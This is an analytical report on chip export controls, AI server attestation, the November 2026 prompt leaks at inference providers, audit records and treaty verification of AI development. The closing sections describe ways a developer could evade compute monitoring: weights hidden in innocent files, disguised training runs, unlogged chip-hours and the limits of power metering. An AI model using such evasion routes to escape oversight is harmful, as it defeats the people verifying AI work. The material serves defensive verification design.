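Data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, and attestation helps little with that. A GPU's signature can confirm that a particular chip is in Johor, but people have to examine contracts and ownership records to find out who ultimately owns or controls the company renting it.

### The Chip Security Act

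The Chip Security Act began as a bill in May 2025 and has changed several times since. The version here is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in late June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted them. Four kinds would qualify:

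1. Periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
2. Periodic statements by a US company, one of its subsidiaries or another trusted organisation that all the chips are accounted for. A US company would have to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of them.
3. Location checks that time signals from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
4. Any other method that, in the Commerce Secretary's judgement, shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

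The bill calls the second kind "attestations", but these are statements by people and need no signature from a chip. An exporter could comply with the Act without any hardware attestation. Dorsey writes that companies would choose the method, but under the June version the Secretary decides, and can set different requirements for different regions and companies.

If the President signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the June version would produce this timetable:

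| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and a mechanism on exported chips | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First report on possible improvements | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement for improved mechanisms, if the Secretary wants one | Two years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

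In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) considers this far too slow. In the May 2025 bill, the basic requirement was due after 180 days. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the word "periodic" in the inspection option, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring the missing chips back for the day. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

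Random inspections can also fail to detect missing chips. If 10 of a site's 1,000 chips have disappeared and an inspector looks for 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is only about 40%. An automatic location check can cover all 1,000 every day, but the owner might defeat it with a copied key. An inspector with a list of serial numbers is harder to fool in that way, so it makes sense to use both methods.

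The reporting duty has become weaker. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering. In the June version, the final rule "may include" such a duty. Both versions allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism first. In both, a lack of confirmation is enough, so a chip that stopped responding would trigger the duty even if nobody could prove that it had left the country.

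The June version would also allow, but not require, the Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The Secretary could waive the Act's requirements if the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers were not enough to deal with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision.

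### Status in December 2026

The Act's sponsors have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported in July that the Chip Security Act would be in a package of changes to the Senate's version. The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would push US allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

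In December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill.

The House text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The next day, RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported that the bill tightens limits on chip exports to China. That fits the earlier reports, but it does not confirm that the final text includes the Chip Security Act or keeps the June wording, because the AI Overwatch Act alone would tighten those limits. The bill was still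 not law on 9 December, so the deadlines in the table could change or never apply.

### Whether it can be done

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that "of course" they could implement the measures.

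Newsroom America, which summarises the interview, notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical, so his account alone is not strong evidence. But less than three weeks after the interview, NVIDIA told its foreign neocloud customers to install a tool that verifies location, which supports his account.

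The trade group's objection makes more sense if it means that nobody has shown that tracking works against a determined smuggler. A tool that locates 100,000 GPUs for willing customers does not show this. But the June version requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law, allows plain inspections, and does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that involve physical changes to hardware. A requirement with those limits seems feasible, though it could be expensive or ineffective.

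### What follows a failed check

The consequences range from a telephone call to a dead chip.

| Consequence | Who imposes it | Effect on chips already in place | Cost if the failure was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | BIS or NVIDIA | None at first | Staff time and perhaps a site visit |
| Lost supply or partner status | NVIDIA | They keep running | Delayed growth |
| Refused licence | BIS | They keep running, but supplying some customers becomes illegal | A lost sale or customer |
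| Chip stops working | Whoever issues operating licences | They stop | Lost computing and interrupted jobs |

An investigation is a suitable response when a check often fails for innocent reasons. If Fleet Intelligence could not confirm the location of 0.1% of 100,000 GPUs, investigators would have 100 chips to look into. Most of these failures might be due to a broken network card or a new firewall. Investigators could clear those cases in a few days while the chips kept working, but the delay would also help a real smuggler.

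NVIDIA can pressure neoclouds to install the tool mainly through its control over their chip supply. Its announcement includes no penalty for refusing, but a company that depends on NVIDIA for its next shipment would find it hard to say no. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Withholding future shipments would be a weaker threat to a front company that needs only one large shipment.

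Besides refusing a licence, BIS can penalise countries and foreign companies. In its November rule, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. Foreign companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List, which restricts what they may buy from the United States. Some of the burden falls on honest buyers. Rudometkin said that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

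The government could also reward a good record. Under the June version of the Act, the Commerce Department would consider whether chips with security mechanisms should be allowed into more countries. Wider access would give exporters a reason to make the checks work, rather than just do the minimum needed to avoid penalties.

A chip that has already reached a secret data centre would keep working despite an investigation, a supply cut or a refused licence, unless it needs continuing permission to run.

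### Chips that need a licence to run

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America, it would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. One way to build such a system is offline licensing. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can deliver the licence by any route, including on a memory stick. It would work like this:

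1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity, a public key belonging to the licensing authority, and a counter that the owner cannot reset.
2. The owner asks for a licence and supplies whatever proof the authority wants, such as an inspection report or a location check.
3. The authority signs a licence that names the chip, carries a serial number and permits a fixed amount of use.
4. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and the serial number. It rejects any number that it has already accepted, so the owner can't use a licence twice.
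5. The chip counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, it slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

A smuggled chip that never contacts anyone escapes a tracking system such as Fleet Intelligence, at least until someone notices it is missing. Under offline licensing, the chip's license expires unless it is renewed, so the system fails closed, as a key broker does.

The size of the allowance involves the same trade-off as the length of a lease on a model's key. Suppose each licence lasts 2,000 running hours and replaces the old one, and owners renew when 500 hours remain. A chip smuggled just after renewal can run continuously for another 83 days. If the licensing authority breaks down, chips renewed on schedule keep working for at least 500 hours, or about three weeks. A 200-hour licence would stop the smuggled chip in just over eight days, but a breakdown of about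 a week could halt every legitimate data centre that depended on the authority.

The owner must also be unable to remove the counter. NVIDIA's recent GPUs accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but an owner could try to reinstall an older version from before licensing began, so the chip would also have to refuse that version. Chips that smugglers already have would be unaffected, since nobody could make the smugglers install the new firmware.

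### Tracking, back doors and kill switches

NVIDIA strongly opposes any feature that would let someone disable its chips remotely. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that in August 2025 the company called a built-in kill switch a permanent flaw that hackers could find and use. NVIDIA compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device that would have let the government decipher private calls and undermined confidence in American communication devices.

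The security argument is sound for a switch that works on command, because a thief who stole the key could shut down hospitals, banks and AI companies at the same moment. With offline licensing, a thief who stole the licensing key could issue licences to smuggled chips, but could not use the key to turn off anyone else's. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to keep the authority from issuing licences until the existing ones ran out, which would give the owners some warning.

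A government that controlled the licensing authority would have a slow kill switch over foreign buyers' chips, because it could stop renewing licences for a whole country and every chip there would stop working within weeks. An international authority, or several authorities that could each renew a licence, would reduce this danger but also make it harder to stop renewals for a smuggler whom one of them wanted to protect.

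Before NVIDIA had announced any tracking, China's internet regulator said it was investigating whether the company's H20 chips, a model for the Chinese market, had features that could report their location or shut them down. Days later, NVIDIA replied that its chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware. Export Compliance Daily reports that some US technology policy experts have criticised compulsory location tracking because they expect it to worry customers about privacy and perhaps lead to more intrusive controls on the chip.

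Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it requires only detection. Dorsey argues that a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without revealing anything about the owner's data, and that companies would have to report only suspected diversion. The privacy argument holds for the timing exchange, which consists of a nonce and a signature. It is weaker for a tool that also collects readings about a fleet, and for the record of locations and users that the June version lets the Secretary keep.

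Under a clause in the June version, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The Act would therefore not compel anyone to build one. But the clause does not forbid the Secretary to require one, and another clause preserves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers. A sceptical buyer in China or Malaysia might reasonably want an outright ban, and Foster's planned bill suggests that the worry about more intrusive controls has some basis.

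NVIDIA's position has also become harder to defend. In 2025 it distinguished hardware back doors from "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as the tool that finds a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when customers could choose whether to use it, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States. It still isn't a kill switch, and a company can see that the software is there, but a customer who removes it is now accountable to NVIDIA.

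## Attestation records as audit evidence

Many companies that run AI models for others offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts or answers after handling a request. In November 2026 researchers found that prompts sent under this promise had leaked from several of these companies. The customers had relied on written policies and contracts. Attestation records can be better evidence than a written policy, but they would have exposed only some of these failures. An auditor can use them only if the provider has kept the right details.

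### Bait in the prompts

According to *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, put canary tokens in two million prompts to AI services. A canary token is bait that exposes whoever uses it. Each one consisted of a unique web link and a set of working keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If somebody tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had taken it from.

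*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, with the earliest breach dating from mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tested some of the stolen keys within hours. The same companies were handling real customers' requests, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

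Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, where the lowest bidder handles each request, some sellers kept customers' prompts and tried the logins they found in them. A Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the lab's model, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Dragos did not name the lab. On 24 November the Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. It said it had switched this off on the affected routes and deleted the saved links.

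Many of these requests had passed through OpenRouter, which gives customers a single connection to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the canary method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. The announcement does not mention attestation.

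Zero-retention policies have exceptions even as written. OpenRouter defines zero retention as no routine storage after processing, but announced that from 27 October it would screen all requests for child sexual abuse material and might keep what it flagged.

### What attestation could have shown

A zero-retention flag is an instruction to the provider's software, and the customer cannot see whether the software follows it. Attestation would have helped with only some of the failures, depending on where the prompt leaked.

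The marketplace sellers are the easiest case. A seller can read a prompt because it reaches the seller's computer unencrypted. If the customer's software had checked a TEE and encrypted the prompt to a key held inside it, as an iPhone does with Private Cloud Compute, a seller in the middle would have received only ciphertext. The same method protects against an intruder on the host of a confidential virtual machine. An attestation report for the last server in the chain would not have been enough, because each company that decrypts the request on the way can copy it.

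MiniMax used its own software for monitoring. If that software ran outside a TEE, on a server that had already decrypted the request, a report from the TEE would not cover it. If it ran inside, it would be part of the approved software, and the server would pass attestation. If the source was published, an outsider could then read it and find the link-saving code.

Two companies that sell attested inference also had incidents that month, and these are better tests of what the technology adds. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala, which runs models only inside TEEs, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker had got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems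 with Phala's production traffic. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. A customer's verifier could have refused the server if the measurements covered the bypass setting and the policy required it to be off.

One of the three removals involved a TEE-based provider. TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so this is more than their share, but a single case is weak evidence that they are riskier than ordinary providers.

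The incident at NEAR AI was harder to detect by attestation. An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the model-serving program. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on the affected server, including those in confidential mode. Miller traces the flaw to an administrative function for which NEAR AI had set no password, and to a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, that let outsiders reach that function. The server was running exactly the software that NEAR AI had approved, so its attestation reports would have been correct before, during and after the attack.

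### Reading the software behind the hash

Anyone who read the published configuration could see that the password was missing. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. According to Miller, its reviewers noted the missing password in August, and in September they noted that only the proxy blocked outside requests to the function. They did not realise that the function could run an attacker's code, and they missed the flaw in the proxy.

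Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's own, missed a flaw in Venice, a service that resells encrypted access to models. The key for encrypting the answers travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, so whoever controlled Venice's server could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that all three companies rely on, and knows of no private inference provider whose bug bounty covers such software. An auditor who sees "open source" and "attested" in a provider's documents should therefore ask who has read the code and which version they read.

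Mistakes in the verification software are also common. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit of six TEE-based inference systems that found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some, a service could pass verification while running the wrong model, or without evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request. The paper also cites a disclosure by the software company Notion that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a zero-retention contract.

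Kang's team wants to replace some manual review with mathematical proof. One of its two systems, Bastion, starts from llama2.c, a small public program for running language models. The team proved that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write its output only to one private channel. If a server's attestation report contains that program's hash, the proof applies to the program on that server, so the hash links the program's identity to its behaviour, which a hash normally doesn't do. But the proof covers models with the layout of Llama-2-7B, and the team's other system runs a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The programs that serve the largest models are much bigger and change often, so for now auditors of those services will have to rely on reviewers and good records.

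### The contents of a useful record

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls for audit records to establish what happened, when and where it happened, what caused it, the outcome, and who or what was involved. An attestation record also needs to show what the verifier compared the machine with at the time, because the outcome depends on that comparison.

| Field | What an auditor cannot tell without it |
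|---|---|
| Machine identity | Whether one healthy server answered on behalf of several |
| Time | Whether the check came before the work it was supposed to protect |
| Nonce | Whether the evidence was fresh |
| Raw evidence | Whether the verifier judged it correctly |
| Version of the reference values | Which software counted as approved |
| Version of the policy | Which faults the operator was willing to accept |
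| Decision and reason | Whether a failure was an outdated version, an unknown program or a network fault |
| Action taken | Whether the machine lost anything by failing |

Operators are more likely to discard the raw evidence than any other field, since the verifier has already reduced it to a short result. Keeping it lets an auditor repeat the check with independent software, which could expose an error like the one CENSUS found in Intel's online service. The auditor also needs the revocation list as it stood at the time of the original check. If a manufacturer later revokes a chip's key, the operator should be able to find every earlier decision that relied on that key.

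Storage space is a weak reason not to keep attestation records. A fleet of 5,000 servers, each checked once a day, produces 150,000 records in 30 days. At 100 kilobytes each, they would fill 15 gigabytes.

A signed report usually contains no trusted timestamp, so an operator who forgot a check could run it a week later and put last week's date on the report. A nonce does not prevent this if the operator chose it. One remedy is to chain the records with hashes, like measurements in a TPM register, and send the latest hash to an outside party every day. Inserting or deleting an old record would then change every later hash, so the chain would no longer match the hashes the outside party already holds. An auditor can also supply nonces directly and without warning.

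### One server's bad night

This log extract is from an imaginary server, R17, that holds a model's weights. The operator's policy stays the same all night. The measurements are shortened to four characters.

| Time | Nonce | Firmware measurement | Reference list | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 5821 | a4f0 | Version 41 | Pass | Key to the weights released |
| 02:14, after a restart | 9037 | c77e | Version 41 | Fail, unknown firmware | Key refused, no new jobs |
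| 02:52 | 1466 | c77e | Version 42 | Pass | Key released |

The measurements show that nobody repaired R17. It had the same firmware at 02:52 as at 02:14, and it passed because someone had added c77e to the reference list in between. An auditor who had only the decisions would see a pass, a failure and another pass, and might assume that somebody had repaired the server.

The auditor should therefore ask who approved version 42 of the list and why. If the manufacturer had published c77e as the measurement of a routine update, and a second engineer had confirmed this before the change, the failure was an administrative slip. But if an engineer added the value to get the server working and never found out where the firmware came from, R17 may be compromised, and so may every other server that has passed because of version 42.

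Auditors need to check the action column against other systems, because it shows only what the operator meant to do. If the scheduler's records show a customer's job starting on R17 at 02:31, the block on new jobs did not work. The key broker's records should show no key going to R17 between 02:14 and 02:52.

The log also narrows down when the firmware could have changed, but only to some time after R17's previous start, because the measurements reported at 01:00 were taken at that start. A TPM's signed reports include a count of restarts. If the count had risen by two between 01:00 and 02:14, R17 would have started once without being checked, and the auditor would need to know what it ran between the two restarts.

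### Servers missing from the log

R17 at least appears in the records. Leaving doubtful servers out of attestation raises the pass rate, because a server that nobody checks cannot fail.

NEAR AI's incident included a gap of this kind. The intruder also reached 18 AI agents on an older deployment that ran outside the company's TEEs, and took chat histories, settings and logs. Even perfect attestation records for the servers inside the TEEs would have contained nothing about those agents.

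Suppose the fleet of 5,000 servers should have produced 150,000 records in a month, but the log has only 147,000, all of them passes. Perhaps 3,000 servers each missed one check during a network fault, which is probably harmless, or perhaps the operator never checked 100 of the servers. The pass rate is 100% in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a list of servers that does not come from the attestation system, such as purchase invoices or the data centre's inventory. NVIDIA's tool for locating exported chips has the same weakness.

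It also helps to start from the work instead of the checks. If the 100 unchecked servers handle 2% of customers' requests, an auditor can pick 150 requests at random and look for a valid check behind each one. The chance that all 150 went to checked servers is:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of exposing the gap. A sample drawn from the list of passes cannot expose it, whatever its size, because the unchecked servers are not on that list.

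Canary tokens add a test that does not depend on the operator's records. They can reveal that data leaked even when every server passed attestation. But they work only if the thief opens a planted link or tries a planted key, so the researchers would not detect someone who only copied prompts to train a model.

### Apple's SOC 3 report

Most companies show customers an outside auditor's opinion rather than the records themselves. Ernst & Young's report on Private Cloud Compute, dated 4 February 2026, is one of the few about attested AI servers. It is a SOC 3, a short report that gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls without listing the individual tests. Ernst & Young followed American and international assurance standards. The American ones are called "attestation standards", but "attestation" there means an accountant's signed opinion and is unrelated to hardware.

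The opinion concerns how Apple admits servers to the service, which it does in signing sessions that may each handle thousands of servers. People from three separate Apple teams must take part. A software toolkit compares each server's measurements with the transparency log, and the server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate. Another control confirms that the offline signing hardware has issued no certificates outside these sessions. This control guards against false certificates, which the transparency log cannot expose.

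EY concluded that the controls were effective from 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025 and gave reasonable assurance that Apple met its commitments on security, processing integrity and confidentiality. This is stronger evidence than Apple's own statements, and it covers a year rather than a single day.

EY's report has considerable exclusions. EY did not examine physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, the three companies that house some of Apple's servers. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. EY gives no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme, on the performance or integrity of its AI services, or on the phones that do the checking. The report also does not cover availability or privacy, the other two categories in the accounting framework. Apple's commitments include deleting users' data, but the report mainly describes how Apple prepares its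 servers, so it is weak evidence of what happened to any particular request.

The period also ended almost a year before Apple announced the expansion to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, so anyone who cites the report as assurance about those machines overstates its scope.

Ordinary users cannot rely on EY's report, even for Apple's own servers. EY restricts the report's use to Apple, members of Apple's security research programme and enterprise customers. Anyone else may read it only after agreeing not to rely on it.

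### The H100's FIPS validation

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and sign data and store keys. NIST runs the validation programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency, and independent laboratories do the testing. NVIDIA's H100 is validated at Level 2, the second of four levels.

The laboratory checks that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, tests itself, manages keys properly and separates its operators' roles. At Level 2, physical tampering must leave visible marks, which help only if someone inspects the module. Level 3 adds more active defences, such as erasing keys when someone opens a cover.

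A FIPS certificate covers a module with a defined boundary, in the listed hardware and firmware versions, running in its approved mode. It does not cover the programs that use the module. The H100's validation therefore doesn't show that a cloud provider has turned on confidential mode, that the driver on the main processor is genuine, or that the model server deletes prompts. It also doesn't cover the Intel or AMD processor in the same server, and researchers have forged attestation reports for such processors.

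When a firmware update fixes a security flaw, the new version is not covered until the programme has validated it, so an operator may have to choose between the validated version and the safer one. The GPU's signed attestation report identifies its firmware, so an auditor can compare that version with the certificate and find out which GPUs in the fleet the validation covers.

### Rules that name attestation

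Sellers of confidential computing often mention security and privacy laws in their marketing. Few of these laws mention the technology.

Under control IA-3(4) of NIST's SP 800-53, "Device Attestation", organisations identify devices by their configuration and known operating state, which they can establish with a cryptographic hash. Under SI-7(9), they verify the integrity of the boot process. Both are enhancements that an agency or company has to choose, because neither is in the low, moderate or high baseline, the sets of controls that NIST recommends as starting points.

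The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering AI servers. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter's security appendix lists confidential computing in attested TEEs, where appropriate, as a way to protect unreleased model weights. It also recommends keeping encryption keys in a TPM. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objective. This part of the code addresses model theft, so a developer could follow it fully and still retain customers' prompts.

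### Rules that attestation can help to meet

Other regimes set a goal and leave the method open. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government agencies, takes its controls from SP 800-53. Its moderate and high baselines include the general control on software and firmware integrity, and attestation records can be evidence for that control. FedRAMP also requires validated cryptography, so a FIPS certificate is directly relevant. An assessor still has to examine staff access, incident response and many other areas that attestation doesn't cover.

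HIPAA, the US law on health information, requires "hardware, software, and/or procedural mechanisms" that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient data. It also requires protection against improper alteration and a way to confirm the identity of anyone seeking access. An attestation log could support all three, but the hospital and the AI provider would still need a contract. The US health department's guidance treats a cloud company as subject to HIPAA even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key, so a provider is not exempt merely because its staff cannot read the data.

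Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It names encryption as an example and calls for regular testing of whether the measures work. Repeated attestation with good records fits that description well. But passing attestation on every server would not be a defence if a regulator found that the company had no lawful basis for processing the data.

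DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, goes a little further. Article 9 covers the confidentiality and integrity of data "in use" as well as in storage or in transit. Its detailed rules require banks and other financial firms to have a policy on encrypting data in use where necessary. If that is impossible, they must process the data in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A confidential virtual machine is an obvious way to comply, and its attestation report is evidence that the protection was on. But the rules do not mention attestation, and a bank could satisfy them with a suitably isolated server of its own.

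A claim that any of these three laws requires attestation is therefore marketing, as is the phrase "HIPAA-certified", since the US health department recognises no such certificate. A GPU cannot comply with the GDPR, because the GDPR applies to the organisations that process personal data.

### RAND's five levels

Companies often use a voluntary benchmark for the security of model weights from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, and Level 2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and Level 5 covers those states' top-priority operations.

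The researchers recommend confidential computing as one of many measures, alongside fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and regular attacks by hired testers. Attestation records cannot prove that a company has reached a security level, because the level covers everything around the weights, including the staff. The records can show that confidential computing was working on particular machines.

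An insider with access to the server room could cheaply carry out TEE.fail, a published memory attack, and the attackers at Level 3 already include insiders. A company that claims Level 3 or higher and relies on server TEEs therefore has to give an auditor evidence of who can physically access the machines, as well as the machines' attestation records.

### The White House accord

Outside audits of AI companies are about to become more common in the United States. Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

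No control standard under the accord requires attestation records yet, because none has been issued. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so the first auditors may have to decide for themselves whether to ask for raw evidence and a full list of servers or accept a summary of passes.

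## Proposals to verify rules on AI development

The companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors. Two rival states that agreed to restrict dangerous AI work would need stronger evidence, because each would suspect the other's developers, chip makers and officials of colluding to cheat. Neither would hand over its models' weights, training data or code to prove compliance. Several proposals would therefore use attested hardware to show what work a cluster did while keeping this information secret.

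Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a detailed account that draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. A typical rule might require a developer to test whether a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. To confirm that the developer obeyed, a treaty partner or regulator has to establish four things:

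1. The developer's declarations about its work are true.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody is hiding a large cluster.

### From secure boot to a signed certificate

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, signed records of how a cluster produced each result. A certificate for a trained model would identify the code and data behind it. An ordinary launch measurement covers the model only if the operator has measured it too, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that not all operators do. The scheme would work like this:

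1. Every processor and AI chip in the cluster uses secure boot, so it starts only approved system software. The developer must be unable to turn secure boot off without leaving evidence.
2. The developer loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where the weights and data will be in memory.
3. The system software logs what the job does. To protect secrets, the log can hold hashes of the model, code and data.
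4. The hardware signs a certificate that covers the log.
5. The treaty partner later picks certificates to check. The developer supplies the original files, which must match the hashes, to a TEE or to a cluster that both sides trust. That machine runs the agreed tests and releases only a short result, such as "pass".

A trusted cluster would be small, and both sides would guard it. The treaty partner would supply and secure the chips so that it could trust the results. The developer would control the outer room, block radio signals and search people as they left to prevent theft of its weights. These measures protect the test even if TEEs are unreliable, but they do not protect the certificate. It comes from a chip in the developer's own building, and owners of current servers can forge attestation reports.

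Step 3 needs the most research. The treaty partner cannot rely on inspecting what leaves the cluster, because a developer could hide a forbidden model's weights inside an innocent-looking file. The system software has to identify the weights from the code and the movement of data. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

A developer could also write a "training" program that overwrites the weights with numbers prepared elsewhere and hidden in the training data. Every hash would be correct, and running the program again would give the same model. Checkers would need extra tests, such as examining the code's structure or requiring the training data to be in random order. A random order defeats attacks that rely on the developer arranging the data in a chosen sequence.

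### When a certificate is missing

A missing certificate might mean a secret training run or a crashed logging program. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty partner first ask for an explanation. It could then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary pause of the cluster or impose partial penalties. If the developer refused to cooperate, the treaty partner could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

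The hardware could also enforce the rule. Under a form of offline licensing, chips would slow down unless the treaty partner confirmed that it had received their certificates. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) favour a stricter regime from an earlier treaty proposal, under which owners would have to power off any hardware whose activity inspectors cannot verify. The inspectors would keep checking that it stays off and, as a last resort, would shut down the whole facility.

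### What 300 random checks can find

The treaty partner does not have to check every certificate. If a fraction f of the logged jobs breaks the rules and it checks n jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result barely depends on whether the log has 50,000 jobs or 50 million. It depends heavily on how rare the violations are.

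| Logged jobs that break the rules | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 3% |

The last row is a problem because a forbidden training run could be one job among 10,000. The treaty partner is more likely to find it by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs. If the run used 5% of the cluster's chip-hours, 300 random samples would almost certainly include at least one from it.

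The formula also assumes that a check always detects a violation. If it does so only half the time, the 95% in the first row falls to about 78%.

A larger problem is that f counts only jobs in the log. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the log accounts for 6.48 million of them, all used for lawful jobs. The treaty partner could check every entry and find nothing wrong, although the missing 720,000 chip-hours are enough to run 1,000 chips for the whole 30 days.

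### Jobs missing from the log

Baker and colleagues propose several ways to detect jobs that a developer fails to report. Each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the approved software can change. If the count is 5,000 and the developer hands over 4,990 certificates, ten are missing. A second counter could increase whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

The treaty partner could also compare the total chip-hours on the certificates with the cluster's capacity, which would reveal the gap of 720,000 chip-hours. The developer might reply that the chips were idle for those hours, so the treaty partner would want an independent measurement, perhaps from power meters.

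Power draw is a poor guide to how much computing a machine does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a power reading cannot rule out. On NVIDIA A100s, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A cheater who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. Letting the treaty partner re-run the declared work, along with other restrictions, cut the limit to 5.9% in the best case, which is equivalent to the output of 590 chips in a cluster of 10,000.

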